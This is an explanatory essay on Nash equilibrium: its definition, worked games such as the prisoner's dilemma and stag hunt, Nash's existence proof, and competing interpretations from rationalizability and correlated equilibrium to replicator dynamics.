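# Nash equilibrium as a prediction of strategic behaviour and as a judgement of outcomes

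## Nash equilibrium and the three questions asked of it

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), a note of about a page that he wrote as a graduate student at Princeton. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book had brought game theory to economists, had a satisfactory account only of two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For larger games, they asked which coalitions would form. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), Nash left out coalitions and assumed that each player acts without communicating or collaborating with anyone. His equilibrium applies to any number of players and any pattern of interests,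 and researchers now use it to analyse auctions, price competition, voting, arms control and animal behaviour. Nash shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

People ask three questions about a Nash equilibrium: whether players will reach it, whether a player should play their part in it, and whether its outcome is good. The definition does not answer any of these questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

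### Players, payoffs and best replies

A finite game consists of some players, a finite list of actions for each player (Nash calls them pure strategies), and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions the players could take. These numbers are utilities, which represent how much a player wants each outcome, counting everything that player cares about, including any fondness for other players. They therefore need not track money or years out of prison. When outcomes depend on chance, players prefer the higher expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

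Players may randomise their choice of action. A mixed strategy gives each action a fixed probability, and a pure strategy is the special case in which one action has all the probability. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give the examples of an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs.

A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. A player's strategy is a best reply if no other strategy would give that player a higher expected payoff, given what the others do. Now write *s* for a profile, *pᵢ*(*s*) for the expected payoff to player *i*, and (*s*; *rᵢ*) for the profile that results when player *i* alone switches to the strategy *rᵢ*. Then *s* is a Nash equilibrium if and only if, for every player *i*,

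*pᵢ*(*s*) = max *pᵢ*(*s*; *rᵢ*), the maximum running over all strategies *rᵢ* open to player *i*.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. In Nash's 1950 note, one strategy profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

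The formula covers only changes made by one player at a time. Two players who would both gain by switching together are still in equilibrium as long as neither gains by switching alone. The formula also compares each player's payoff only with that player's other payoffs, so it doesn't weigh one player's gain against another's loss. Nash thought it needlessly restrictive to assume that different people's payoffs are comparable, even in games where players can bargain and form coalitions.

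A mixed strategy can be a best reply only if every action it uses is also a best reply. Its payoff is an average of the payoffs to those actions, so if one did worse than the rest, the player would gain by dropping it. A player who mixes in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent among the actions in the mix, and this condition helps in finding equilibria.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players, Row and Column, can cooperate or defect. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

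| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. If both cooperate, Row can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, so that cell is not an equilibrium. If Row cooperates while Column defects, Row can go from 0 to 1 by defecting, and Column can make the same gain when the roles are reversed, so neither of those cells is an equilibrium. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation falls from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is an equilibrium.

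Allowing mixed strategies adds no other equilibria. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + 4*q* from defecting, which is larger for every *q*. Defection is therefore the only best reply to any strategy, so no equilibrium gives cooperation a positive probability.

In the stag hunt, each of two hunters chooses between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone.

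| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, so neither switches. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0, so again neither switches. In the two remaining cells, one hunts stag and the other hare, and either would do better by switching. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies.

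The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. If Column hunts stag with probability *q*, Row expects 4*q* from the stag and 3 from the hare. Row is willing to mix only when the two are equal, which happens at *q* = 3/4, and the same holds for Column. So if each hunts stag with probability 3/4, each is playing a best reply and expects a payoff of 3. This equilibrium is odd because neither hunter has a positive reason to choose 3/4 over any other probability; each hunter's mix only keeps the other indifferent. But the number is useful because stag is the better bet only when a hunter believes the other will hunt stag with probability above 3/4.

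### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other face. In the only equilibrium, both players use a mixed strategy, choosing at random and showing heads half the time. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

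The proof turns the search for an equilibrium into a search for a fixed point, a point that a mapping leaves where it is. Start from any profile. For each player and each action, work out how much more the player would get by switching entirely to that action, and count zero if the switch would not help. Add these gains to the probabilities the player now gives the actions, then scale everything down so that the probabilities again sum to one. The result is a new profile, and the rule that leads from old to new is continuous: small changes in the old profile make small changes in the new. Brouwer's theorem, a standard result in topology, says that a continuous mapping of such a space into itself must leave at least one point unmoved. An unmoved profile has to be an equilibrium. Every mixed strategy uses at least one action that does no better than the strategy's own average, and this action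 receives no addition. If any other action had received one, the scaling down would have cut the first action's probability and the profile would have moved. So no action offers a gain to anybody, which is the definition of equilibrium. (The 1950 note had used a related theorem by Shizuo Kakutani.)

The only information about payoffs this argument uses is what each player would gain by changing their own strategy. Suppose we add 3 to each player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma above whenever the other player defects. Neither player controls their own bonus, so their best replies don't change, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But it now gives each player 4, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. The same proof leads to mutual defection in both games, although that outcome is worse for both players than mutual cooperation in the original game and better for both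 in the modified one.

Nash's proof also does not describe how players might reach an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that applying the mapping repeatedly leads to it. For example, rotating a disc about its centre leaves the centre fixed, but every other point stays the same distance from it, however many times the rotation is repeated. The mapping in Nash's proof is a mathematical device, and the proof does not require anyone to adjust their behaviour by it.

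### Better for whom, and by what standard

Judging an outcome therefore requires concepts from outside the definition of equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-better than another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. It is Pareto-efficient if no feasible outcome is Pareto-better than it. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is efficient and Pareto-better than mutual defection. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are also efficient, because every other outcome is worse for the defector. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome and the only equilibrium.

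Whether mutual cooperation is efficient depends partly on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition that the payoff for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. Here the condition holds, since 3 exceeds 2.5. If the lone defector received 9 instead of 5, it would fail. Each player could then expect 3.45, rather than 3 from mutual cooperation, if both cooperated independently with probability 0.7.

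Efficiency is a weak test, as the 5, 0 cell suggests. Ranking outcomes more fully requires a welfare standard, such as the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off player. The total payoff is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defection and 2 for mutual defection. The worst-off player's payoffs are 3, 0 and 1. Both standards rank mutual cooperation highest, but they rank the other two outcomes in opposite orders. Unlike finding an equilibrium, adding up payoffs also requires a common scale on which one player's 5 can make up for another player's 0.

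People other than the players may also have a stake in the outcome. Holt and Roth liken such dilemmas to price wars, in which firms undercut each other until the price falls to cost. This leaves the firms worse off and their customers better off. Under a standard that includes the customers' interests, the equilibrium may well rank above the high-price agreement the firms would have preferred.

In the stag hunt, by contrast, hunting stag together is best by all of the same standards and is also an equilibrium. Both hunting hare is another equilibrium, but it is worse for both players. Nash remarked in 1950 that all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs but that this "need not occur in general", and the stag hunt is a simple case in which it does not.

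### Prediction, recommendation, evaluation

Predicting means saying what players will do. Recommending means saying what a player should do to achieve their own goals, whatever those are. Evaluating means saying how good an outcome is by a stated standard.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an equilibrium theorist predicts mutual defection. This prediction can be tested, and people who play the game for money often cooperate, as two did in the experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. The recommendation is to defect, and it is unusually robust because a player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting pays more whatever the other does. The evaluation is that mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

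The concept helps less in the stag hunt, where both players hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Predicting "an equilibrium" is therefore not very informative, and advising a player to play their part in one does not help them choose between stag and hare. Nash recognised this difficulty and called a game solvable only if any equilibrium strategy of one player, paired with any equilibrium strategy of the other, is also an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, but the stag hunt does not, because a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter is not in equilibrium. For another unsolvable game among his examples, with two pure equilibria that favour different players, he noted that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of them, a prediction based on evidence rather than on his definition.

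The word "normative" makes these distinctions harder to keep. Game theorists often use it for the part of their subject that gives advice rather than predicts behaviour. In moral philosophy and welfare economics, a normative claim is often a claim about which outcomes are better. Suppose someone calls the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma "the normative solution". If they mean that each player serves their own ends best by defecting, they are correct on the usual view of rational choice. But the claim is false if it means that mutual defection is the outcome to hope for, so long as only the two players count, whether the standard is total payoff or the payoff of the worse-off player.

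A decent player might cooperate, but the table may then misstate that player's utilities. Suppose the entries are sums of money, and each player cares about the other's money exactly as much as their own. Each player's utility is then 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is the best reply whatever the other player does. Decency of this kind changes the game, so it does not affect the advice to defect for a player whose utilities really are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A more radical objection is that even this player would cooperate if fully rational, which requires a separate answer.

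Some current research routinely keeps the questions separate. In *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study large populations in which some players optimise and the rest copy the majority. They list prescription, prediction and the end point of learning among the meanings of equilibrium, and separately measure how far the equilibria fall short of the social optimum. In some of their games, the optimisers get more than they would at the social optimum, which cannot be inferred from the fact of equilibrium alone.

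### Tucker's two prisoners

The prisoner's dilemma is famous because its equilibrium is not a good outcome. Harold Kuhn, a friend of Nash's from their student days, told the story of its origin at a seminar published as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues' *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994). In the spring of 1950 Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, was on leave at Stanford, where offices were scarce and he was given one among the psychologists. One of them asked what he was working on and invited him to give a talk about it. Tucker devised the example for that talk to explain game theory and Nash's equilibria, and to show how an equilibrium could be socially undesirable. In it, a prosecutor gives each of two prisoners a reason to confess, and both end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

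According to Holt and Roth, Tucker had seen Dresher and Flood's payoffs on a blackboard at RAND, so he devised the story that made them memorable, but not the payoffs themselves. His handout, which Rasmusen (2005) dates to May 1950, was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the term "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The second example in Nash's 1951 paper is also a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both take one action and −1 if both take the other, and if their actions differ, one gets 10 and the other −10. In the only equilibrium, both get −1. Nash recorded this solution without mentioning that the players had done badly.

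### Four views of what an equilibrium means

Theorists have since defended several accounts of why it matters whether a profile is an equilibrium, two of which go back to interpretations in Nash's doctoral thesis. On one view, rational players who know enough about the game and each other must expect an equilibrium. On another, players learn by adjusting towards strategies with higher payoffs, and they stop adjusting only at an equilibrium. A dissenting view holds that fully rational players would reach the outcome that is better for everyone, even in the prisoner's dilemma. The most modest view treats equilibrium as a test for advice, agreements and rules. If one of these fails the test, someone will have reason to ignore or break it.

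## The view that rational players must expect an equilibrium

Nash argued for this view in a closing section of his thesis, "Motivation and Interpretation". He left the section out of his 1951 paper, but other game theorists soon proposed the same argument. It became the usual explanation of why equilibrium matters (Giocoli 2004, *Nash Equilibrium*).

The argument concerns a game played once by rational players who know its whole structure. According to Nash, a rational prediction of their play should be unique, and the players should be able to deduce and use it. Knowing what to expect of the others should also not lead any player to deviate from it.

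Suppose some prediction meets these demands, and call the profile it names *s*. Since both players can deduce *s*, Row knows what Column will do. If Row had a better reply to Column's part of *s* than Row's own part, Row would switch to it, and Row's knowledge of the prediction would have made the prediction false. So Row's part must be a best reply to Column's. The same reasoning applies to Column, so *s* is an equilibrium. Eric van Damme, a speaker at the seminar published by Kuhn and colleagues, said that a theory of rational play that predicted anything else would destroy itself. If a theory predicted mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Row would expect Column to cooperate and would then defect.

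Van Damme traced the reasoning to what von Neumann and Morgenstern called their "indirect argument". They supposed that a satisfactory theory of two-person zero-sum games exists and that both players know it. Each player must then assume that the opponent knows their strategy, because the opponent can deduce it from the theory. Only an equilibrium strategy is worth playing under that assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not extend the argument to other games, where they thought players would form coalitions and make agreements outside the rules.

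Another reason to be careful about extending it is that, in a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy also protects a player who has no idea what the opponent will do. Someone who shows heads half the time in the coin-matching game breaks even on average against any opponent. As Giocoli observes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution does not require players to foresee each other's moves, whereas Nash's requires them to foresee those moves correctly. A hunter who hunts the stag because they expect the other hunter to do the same gets 4 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong.

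### What uniqueness contributes

Nash argues that if rational players can deduce exactly one prediction, it is an equilibrium. This leaves open whether a given game has such a prediction, and it is hard to see how the stag hunt could. No player who knew the prediction "both hunt stag" would depart from it, and the same is true of "both hunt hare". To deduce a single prediction, the players need a further principle for choosing among equilibria.

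If a game has more than one equilibrium, the argument no longer shows which one rational players will reach, or even that they will reach one at all. Row may act on the stag equilibrium while Column acts on the hare equilibrium, and then they end up at neither.

Nash seems to have seen that players might have different equilibria in mind. His argument in the thesis yields a prediction only for the games he called solvable, in which strategies chosen from different equilibria still form an equilibrium.

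The demand that players be able to deduce the prediction also depends on there being only one equilibrium. The economist Leif Johansen made this demand explicit in 1982, in a postulate that if a decision is the rational one for a player, the other player can predict it correctly. Hu and Kaneko (2026) reconstruct his reasoning in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games* and note that he confined it to games with a single equilibrium. If Column can rationally hunt either stag or hare, Row cannot deduce which one Column will hunt, even by retracing Column's reasoning perfectly.

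Mixed strategies raise a smaller difficulty, since a player who is indifferent among several actions has no particular reason to mix them in the predicted proportions. In 1973 John Harsanyi suggested a way round this in which nobody has to randomise. Each player picks a definite action, and the probabilities in the mixed strategy describe the other players' beliefs about that choice.

### What rationality alone implies

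In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, working separately, asked how far players could narrow down what each would do if they knew only the game and one another's rationality. Their answer is the set of rationalizable strategies, found by elimination in rounds. The first round removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about what the others will do. Each later round removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief confined to the strategies that remain, and the process stops when no more can be removed.

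The first round assumes only that the players are rational. The second also assumes that each player knows the others are rational, and the third that each player knows the others know this. The whole procedure assumes common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a two-player game, the procedure removes exactly the strategies that would be removed by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated ones. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The elimination is repeated because removing dominated strategies can leave a smaller game in which more strategies are dominated.

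Any action that a player uses in an equilibrium is rationalizable, since it is a best reply to the belief that the others will play their parts. But players who all choose rationalizable actions may not reach an equilibrium, as the stag hunt shows. Suppose Row hunts stag because Row is certain that Column will. Row can explain Column's expected choice by supposing that Column is certain Row will hunt stag, and can repeat the explanation at every further level without supposing that anyone is irrational. Meanwhile Column hunts hare, certain that Row will hunt hare, and has an equally long explanation. Both players choose a best reply to what they believe, and both believe the other is rational. Row gets 0 and Column gets 3. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because Row would have done better by hunting hare, but Row chose stag because of a false belief about Column and made no error in reasoning.

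It would be convenient if the trouble came only from having several equilibria. It does not, as this game shows:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |

The only equilibrium is Middle and Centre, even if the players may randomise. Yet all six strategies are rationalizable. Top is the best reply to Right, Right is the best reply to Bottom, Bottom is the best reply to Left, and Left is the best reply to Top. Because these best replies form a cycle, a player can defend any of the four choices with a chain of beliefs about what the other player will do and why. Nash's uniqueness demand is therefore met only if there is a single outcome that rational players could expect, and a game with a single equilibrium can fail to meet it.

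### Games in which the argument succeeds

If the elimination procedure leaves each player with one strategy, the players can deduce the prediction and Nash's argument succeeds. The surviving profile is then the game's only equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is the easiest case, because the first round of elimination removes cooperation.

Some games take more steps to solve. Suppose two firms choose at the same time how much to produce, each unit costs 1 to make, and the price is 13 minus the total output (or zero, if the total is above 13). If its rival produces *y*, a firm's best reply is (12 − *y*)/2, or nothing if *y* is above 12. No rational firm produces more than 6, the best reply to a rival that produces nothing. A firm that knows this about its rival will produce at least 3, the best reply to 6. Knowing that, neither firm will produce more than 4.5, and so neither will produce less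 than 3.75. Further steps narrow the range towards 4, the equilibrium output for each firm. The firms can therefore reason their way to an equilibrium, but each step requires another level of trust, first that the rival is rational, then that the rival trusts them to be rational, and so on.

If a third firm with the same costs joins the market, any firm's two rivals might produce 6 each, and its best reply to their total of 12 is to produce nothing. The lower limit therefore never rises above zero, the upper limit never falls below 6, and every output in between is rationalizable. The firms still have an equilibrium, at 3 each, but common knowledge of rationality no longer implies that they will choose it.

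### What the players must know

In most games, then, rationality alone does not guarantee an equilibrium. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives additional conditions that are sufficient. It begins with an observation that follows directly from the definition of equilibrium. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows which strategies the others have chosen, then the choices form an equilibrium.

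Players rarely know each other's choices, so the main theorems concern their conjectures. A conjecture consists of the probabilities a player assigns to the others' possible choices. In these theorems, a player knows something if they assign it probability 1, and something is mutually known if every player knows it, whether or not they know that the others know it.

The theorem for two players is that if both payoff functions, both players' rationality and both conjectures are mutually known, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Column's conjecture about Row serves as Row's mixed strategy, and Row's conjecture about Column serves as Column's mixed strategy.

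Column knows Row's payoffs, knows Row's conjecture about what Column will do, and knows that Row will make a best reply to that conjecture. Any action that Column thinks Row might choose must therefore be a best reply to Row's conjecture. The same proof works with the roles reversed.

This does not require common knowledge, which surprised people in the field. Each player needs to know what the other thinks, but not whether the other knows that they know it. Aumann and Brandenburger list more than a dozen earlier works, including some of their own, that had linked equilibrium to common knowledge.

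The theorem rules out the hunting trip described above, because if Row had known that Column expected Row to hunt hare, Row would have worked out that Column would hunt hare too. But the theorem guarantees only that the players' conjectures form an equilibrium, and their actions may not form one. Suppose each hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 3/4, and both know this. Stag and hare then have the same expected payoff, so Row may hunt stag while Column hunts hare. Row again gets nothing, even though every condition of the theorem is satisfied.

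With three or more players the conditions are stronger. The players must still have mutual knowledge of the payoff functions and of one another's rationality, but now their conjectures must be common knowledge, and they must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. The prior must also give positive probability to all these conditions holding together. Under these conditions, all the other players have the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form an equilibrium.

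Aumann and Brandenburger use examples to show that none of these conditions can be dropped. In one of them, Row and Column play the coin-matching game while a third player, Matt, decides whether to bet on them. The bet pays Matt 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ, and declining pays 2. In the only equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt declines. But suppose Matt thinks the coins will match three times out of four, although he agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. He then values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. Row and Column know what he thinks and disagree with him. Everyone is rational, all the conjectures are common knowledge, and everyone agrees that each coin is fair and that Matt bets. Yet these beliefs are not an equilibrium, because Matt would do better to decline if the two fair coins were independent. The players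 lack a common prior. In another example with the same game, they have a common prior but the conjectures are only mutually known, and equilibrium fails again.

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how one person could know what another expects with the case of a woman buying a car. She knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, and therefore knows what he expects of her. They add that they do not want to make too much of this example. Elsewhere they summarise the limits of their approach as "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what," meaning that it describes what players do and believe without explaining their behaviour or saying what they should do.

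This leaves a premise of Nash's argument without support. Giocoli divides the idea of equilibrium into two hypotheses, that players maximise and that their expectations about each other are correct, and he complains that the usual explanations concentrate on the first and treat the second only briefly. The 1995 theorems state the second hypothesis clearly, but they assume it. They show that players who understand each other well enough will have beliefs in equilibrium, not that intelligent players will understand each other that well.

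### The Bayesian objection

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had already made a more radical objection in 1982. On the Bayesian account of rational choice, a person facing uncertainty gives each possibility a subjective probability, a measure of their confidence in it, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Kadane and Larkey saw no reason to treat an opponent differently from any other uncertain thing. They wrote that for a player in a game played once, "all aspects of his opinion except his [opinion] about his opponent's behavior are irrelevant" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015).

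In the coin-matching game, this makes the equilibrium strategy look like odd advice. Suppose you win 1 if the coins match, lose 1 if they don't, and think your opponent will show heads with probability 0.6. On average, showing heads earns you 0.2, while the equilibrium strategy of randomising equally earns you nothing. You should play the equilibrium strategy only if it is a best reply to what you expect your opponent to do, and then you should play it for that reason, not because it is part of an equilibrium.

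Von Neumann and Morgenstern would have rejected the starting point. According to Giocoli, they refused to treat an opponent's choice as a chance event because it comes from a will that may be as rational as one's own, and Nash avoided such probabilities too. Their view has some merit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes a related point about chess and poker, where a player who works out the opponent's best reply does far better than one who just assigns odds to the opponent's moves. But a sensible Bayesian can accept all of this, because the opponent's payoffs and rationality are evidence that a good opinion takes into account. This evidence supports the conclusion that the opponent will choose a rationalizable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is enough to determine the opponent's choice. In the stag hunt, it rules out neither strategy, so a hunter may assign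 any probability to the other's choosing stag. The objection therefore still holds only in games where rationalizability leaves the players' choices open.

### Aumann's reply

Robert Aumann answered in 1987 by accepting the Bayesian starting point and showing that it implies a correlated equilibrium, a concept he had introduced in 1974.

| | Column yields | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
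| **Row goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a device picks one of three cells with equal probability (both yield, only Row yields, or only Column yields) and tells each driver only their own part. If Row hears "go", Row knows that Column has heard "yield", so going gives Row 7 and yielding would give 6. If Row hears "yield", Column is equally likely to have heard either word, so yielding gives Row 4 on average and going gives 3.5. Row does best to obey in both cases, and so does Column. A correlated equilibrium is a set of probabilities for the strategy profiles under which no player who learns only their own part gains by doing something else.

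In this equilibrium, each driver's expected payoff is 5. Without the device, there is an equilibrium in which each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67. Independent mixed strategies could not produce the device's pattern, in which each driver sometimes goes but they never both go. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which a player's own recommended action gives no information about anyone else's.

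Aumann's result does not require a device. Whatever players have seen, heard or thought before they choose can do the same job. Suppose that the players have a common prior and that each of them is rational in every state of the world, where a state includes what everybody does as well as what everybody believes. Then the overall pattern of their choices is a correlated equilibrium. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, and nobody needs to know anyone else's conjecture. (Some readers have worried that players whose actions belong to the state have no freedom left. Aumann and Brandenburger answer that a player may do whatever they like, and if they do something else, the state is a different one.)

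The result limits how badly rational players can misread each other. In the stag hunt, if there is some prior probability that Row hunts stag while Column hunts hare, Row must allow for it on deciding to hunt stag. The two hunters who were both certain therefore cannot have a common prior that gave their pairing any chance. Mismatches still happen 3/8 of the time in the mixed equilibrium, where each hunts stag with probability 3/4, and no correlated equilibrium of this game makes them more frequent.

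How convincing this is depends on whether one accepts the common prior. Aumann holds that if two people disagree, one must have seen something the other has not. But the Bayesian rules govern only how a person keeps their probabilities consistent and revises them, and do not require two strangers to start from the same ones. The opponent of Kadane and Larkey's player need not share that player's prior. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proved in 1987 that common knowledge of rationality without a common prior gives only rationalizability, in the version that lets players believe the others' choices are correlated. Getting from there to an equilibrium requires the common prior, which is an assumption about the players' backgrounds rather than their rationality.

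### Decision before play

In a Waseda University working paper, Hu and Kaneko defend Nash's theory without assuming correct beliefs or shared priors. They read it as an account of how one person, thinking alone before a game played once, can reach both a prediction and a decision. They believe it describes such thinking more faithfully than rationalizability, which textbooks often treat as the faithful account.

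Their case depends on the difference between "some" and "all". Under rationalizability, Row may choose any strategy that is a best reply to *some* prediction of what Column could decide. Under Nash's theory as they formulate it, Row's choice must be a best reply to *all* the predictions that Row's reasoning leaves open, and Column's choice must meet the same standard. They regard "for some" as "highly speculative", because it lets Row predict one of Column's possible choices without any reason for preferring it to the rest. They argue that a player who respects the other as an independent decision-maker will not do that.

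They then look for the largest sets of choices, one for each player, that satisfy the "for all" rule together. If a game is solvable in Nash's sense, these sets contain exactly the equilibrium strategies. The stag hunt has no largest pair of sets. Stag with stag satisfies the rule and hare with hare satisfies it, but the two cannot be merged, since stag is a bad reply to hare. Hu and Kaneko accept that reasoning gives out here and that the players need something more, such as a social norm. They do not count this as a failure, since on their view the theory has correctly marked the point at which reasoning from the payoffs stops being enough. (They work with pure strategies, so in this form the theory has nothing to offer in the coin-matching game, though they think it could accommodate randomising.)

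The criticism of "for some" is a good objection to using rationalizability as a method of choosing. The stag hunter who was certain that Column would also hunt stag had no good grounds for that certainty. But a player who is uncertain may still have to act, and the usual approach is to weigh the possibilities, as Kadane and Larkey recommended. A hunter who assigns a probability of 0.9 to Column hunting stag has not picked a prediction arbitrarily, and hunting stag is then the better bet even though it is not the best reply to everything Column might do.

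The two accounts differ most clearly in the nine-cell game. It has one equilibrium and is therefore solvable, so the "for all" rule selects Middle for Row and Centre for Column, while rationalizability excludes no strategies. Centre is the only strategy in the table to which Middle is the best reply. Row has reason to choose Middle if Row thinks that Column follows Hu and Kaneko's rule and expects Row to follow it too. If Row instead suspects that Column will play Left, Bottom gives Row 3 and Middle gives 2, and Row can suspect this without thinking Column irrational.

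## The view that equilibrium is where learning comes to rest

Row's difficulty in that game is a lack of evidence about how people in Column's position behave. Someone who had played it hundreds of times against different opponents would have plenty of evidence and wouldn't need a theory of what rational people must think. Nash's thesis contains another account of equilibrium, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, that relies on this kind of experience.

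Nash imagined a large population for each position in the game. Each time the game is played, the players are one randomly chosen person from each population. These people need not have "full knowledge of the total structure of the game" or be able to reason in complicated ways, but they do gather information about the payoff from each pure strategy. Suppose that a stable fraction of each population uses each strategy. The fractions then work like a mixed strategy. If three quarters of a population hunt stag, meeting a random member is the same gamble as meeting one person who hunts stag with probability 3/4. People who have learned how each strategy does against these fractions will use only those with the highest expected payoff. Every strategy in use is then a best reply, so the fractions form an equilibrium.

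On this account, players don't have to randomise or work out what anyone else is thinking. Its weakness is that Nash assumed the fractions were stable. His argument shows only that if they have settled, they have settled at an equilibrium.

For about forty years, very few people knew of this argument. In the seminar published by Kuhn and colleagues, Kuhn said that Nash had included it only in his thesis. Reinhard Selten, who shared the Nobel prize with Nash and Harsanyi, added that textbooks did not mention it and that game theorists thought of mixed strategies as deliberate randomising. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price arrived at the population picture independently in 1973, and did not realise at first that their concept of stability was related to Nash's. By the time of the seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull and a few others had begun to write about Nash's argument.

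### How the shares change

Biologists also supplied the law of motion that Nash's account lacked. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed it in 1978, and it is now known as the replicator equation. Let *xₛ* be the share of a population that uses strategy *s*. Let *u*(*s*, *x*) be the average payoff to *s* at the current shares *x*, and *ū*(*x*) the average payoff across the whole population. The share of *s* then changes at the rate

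*dxₛ*/*dt* = *xₛ* [*u*(*s*, *x*) − *ū*(*x*)].

Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, and those with below-average payoffs become rarer. In biology, the payoff is the number of surviving offspring, who inherit their parent's strategy. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that other processes follow the same equation on average, such as people copying those more successful than themselves, or learners repeating an action more often the higher its past payoffs.

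Suppose the stag hunters all come from one population, and a share *x* of them hunts stag. Stag pays 4*x* on average and hare pays 3, so the equation becomes

*dx*/*dt* = *x*(1 − *x*)(4*x* − 3).

Stag hunting spreads if *x* is above 3/4 and dies out if *x* is below it. All three equilibria of the game are resting points, but small disturbances affect them differently. If everyone hunts hare and a few hunters switch to stag, the population goes back to hare. A population of stag hunters likewise recovers from a few switches to hare. At the mixed equilibrium of 3/4, even the slightest disturbance sends the population to one extreme or the other. The starting point therefore determines which equilibrium the population reaches, which reasoning alone could not settle. A population that starts with 80 per cent stag hunters ends up hunting only stag, while one that starts with 70 per cent ends up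 hunting only hare. The average payoff in the second population first drops from 2.86 to about 2.44, then rises to 3 as the last stag hunters disappear.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let *x* be the share of the population that cooperates. A cooperator earns 3*x* on average and a defector earns 1 + 4*x*. Defectors always earn 1 + *x* more, so cooperation shrinks from any starting share below 1. As it shrinks, defectors have fewer cooperators to profit from, and the population's average payoff, 1 + 3*x* − *x*², falls. If almost everyone cooperates at the start, the average falls from nearly 3 to 1.

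Selection can either raise or lower the average payoff. Suppose we again give each player a bonus of 3 whenever the other defects. The bonus raises the payoffs of cooperators and defectors by the same amount, so their shares follow the same path as before. But the average payoff is now 4 − *x*², which rises from 3 to 4 as cooperation disappears.

Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" implied that, under certain assumptions about genetics, natural selection raises the average fitness of a population to a maximum. In the 1960s Patrick Moran found examples in which average fitness falls, using a model where two genes shape a trait. His examples did not involve a game, and according to Selten, the prospects for maximising fitness are worse still when the success of one animal's behaviour depends on what the others do.

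### What a resting point implies

Weibull made Nash's argument precise at the seminar. He considered populations in which people switch only among strategies already in use, judging by current payoffs. He required that whenever some strategies have higher payoffs than their population's average, at least one of them has a positive growth rate. The replicator equation and many other rules meet this requirement.

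Weibull showed that such a population is at an equilibrium if it is at rest with every strategy in use, or if its state is stable, meaning that small disturbances do not drive it away. He also showed that if a path starts with every strategy in use and converges, its limit is an equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, if the limit were not an equilibrium, some strategy would have a higher payoff than the average near the limit. Its share would keep growing there, so the path could not converge.

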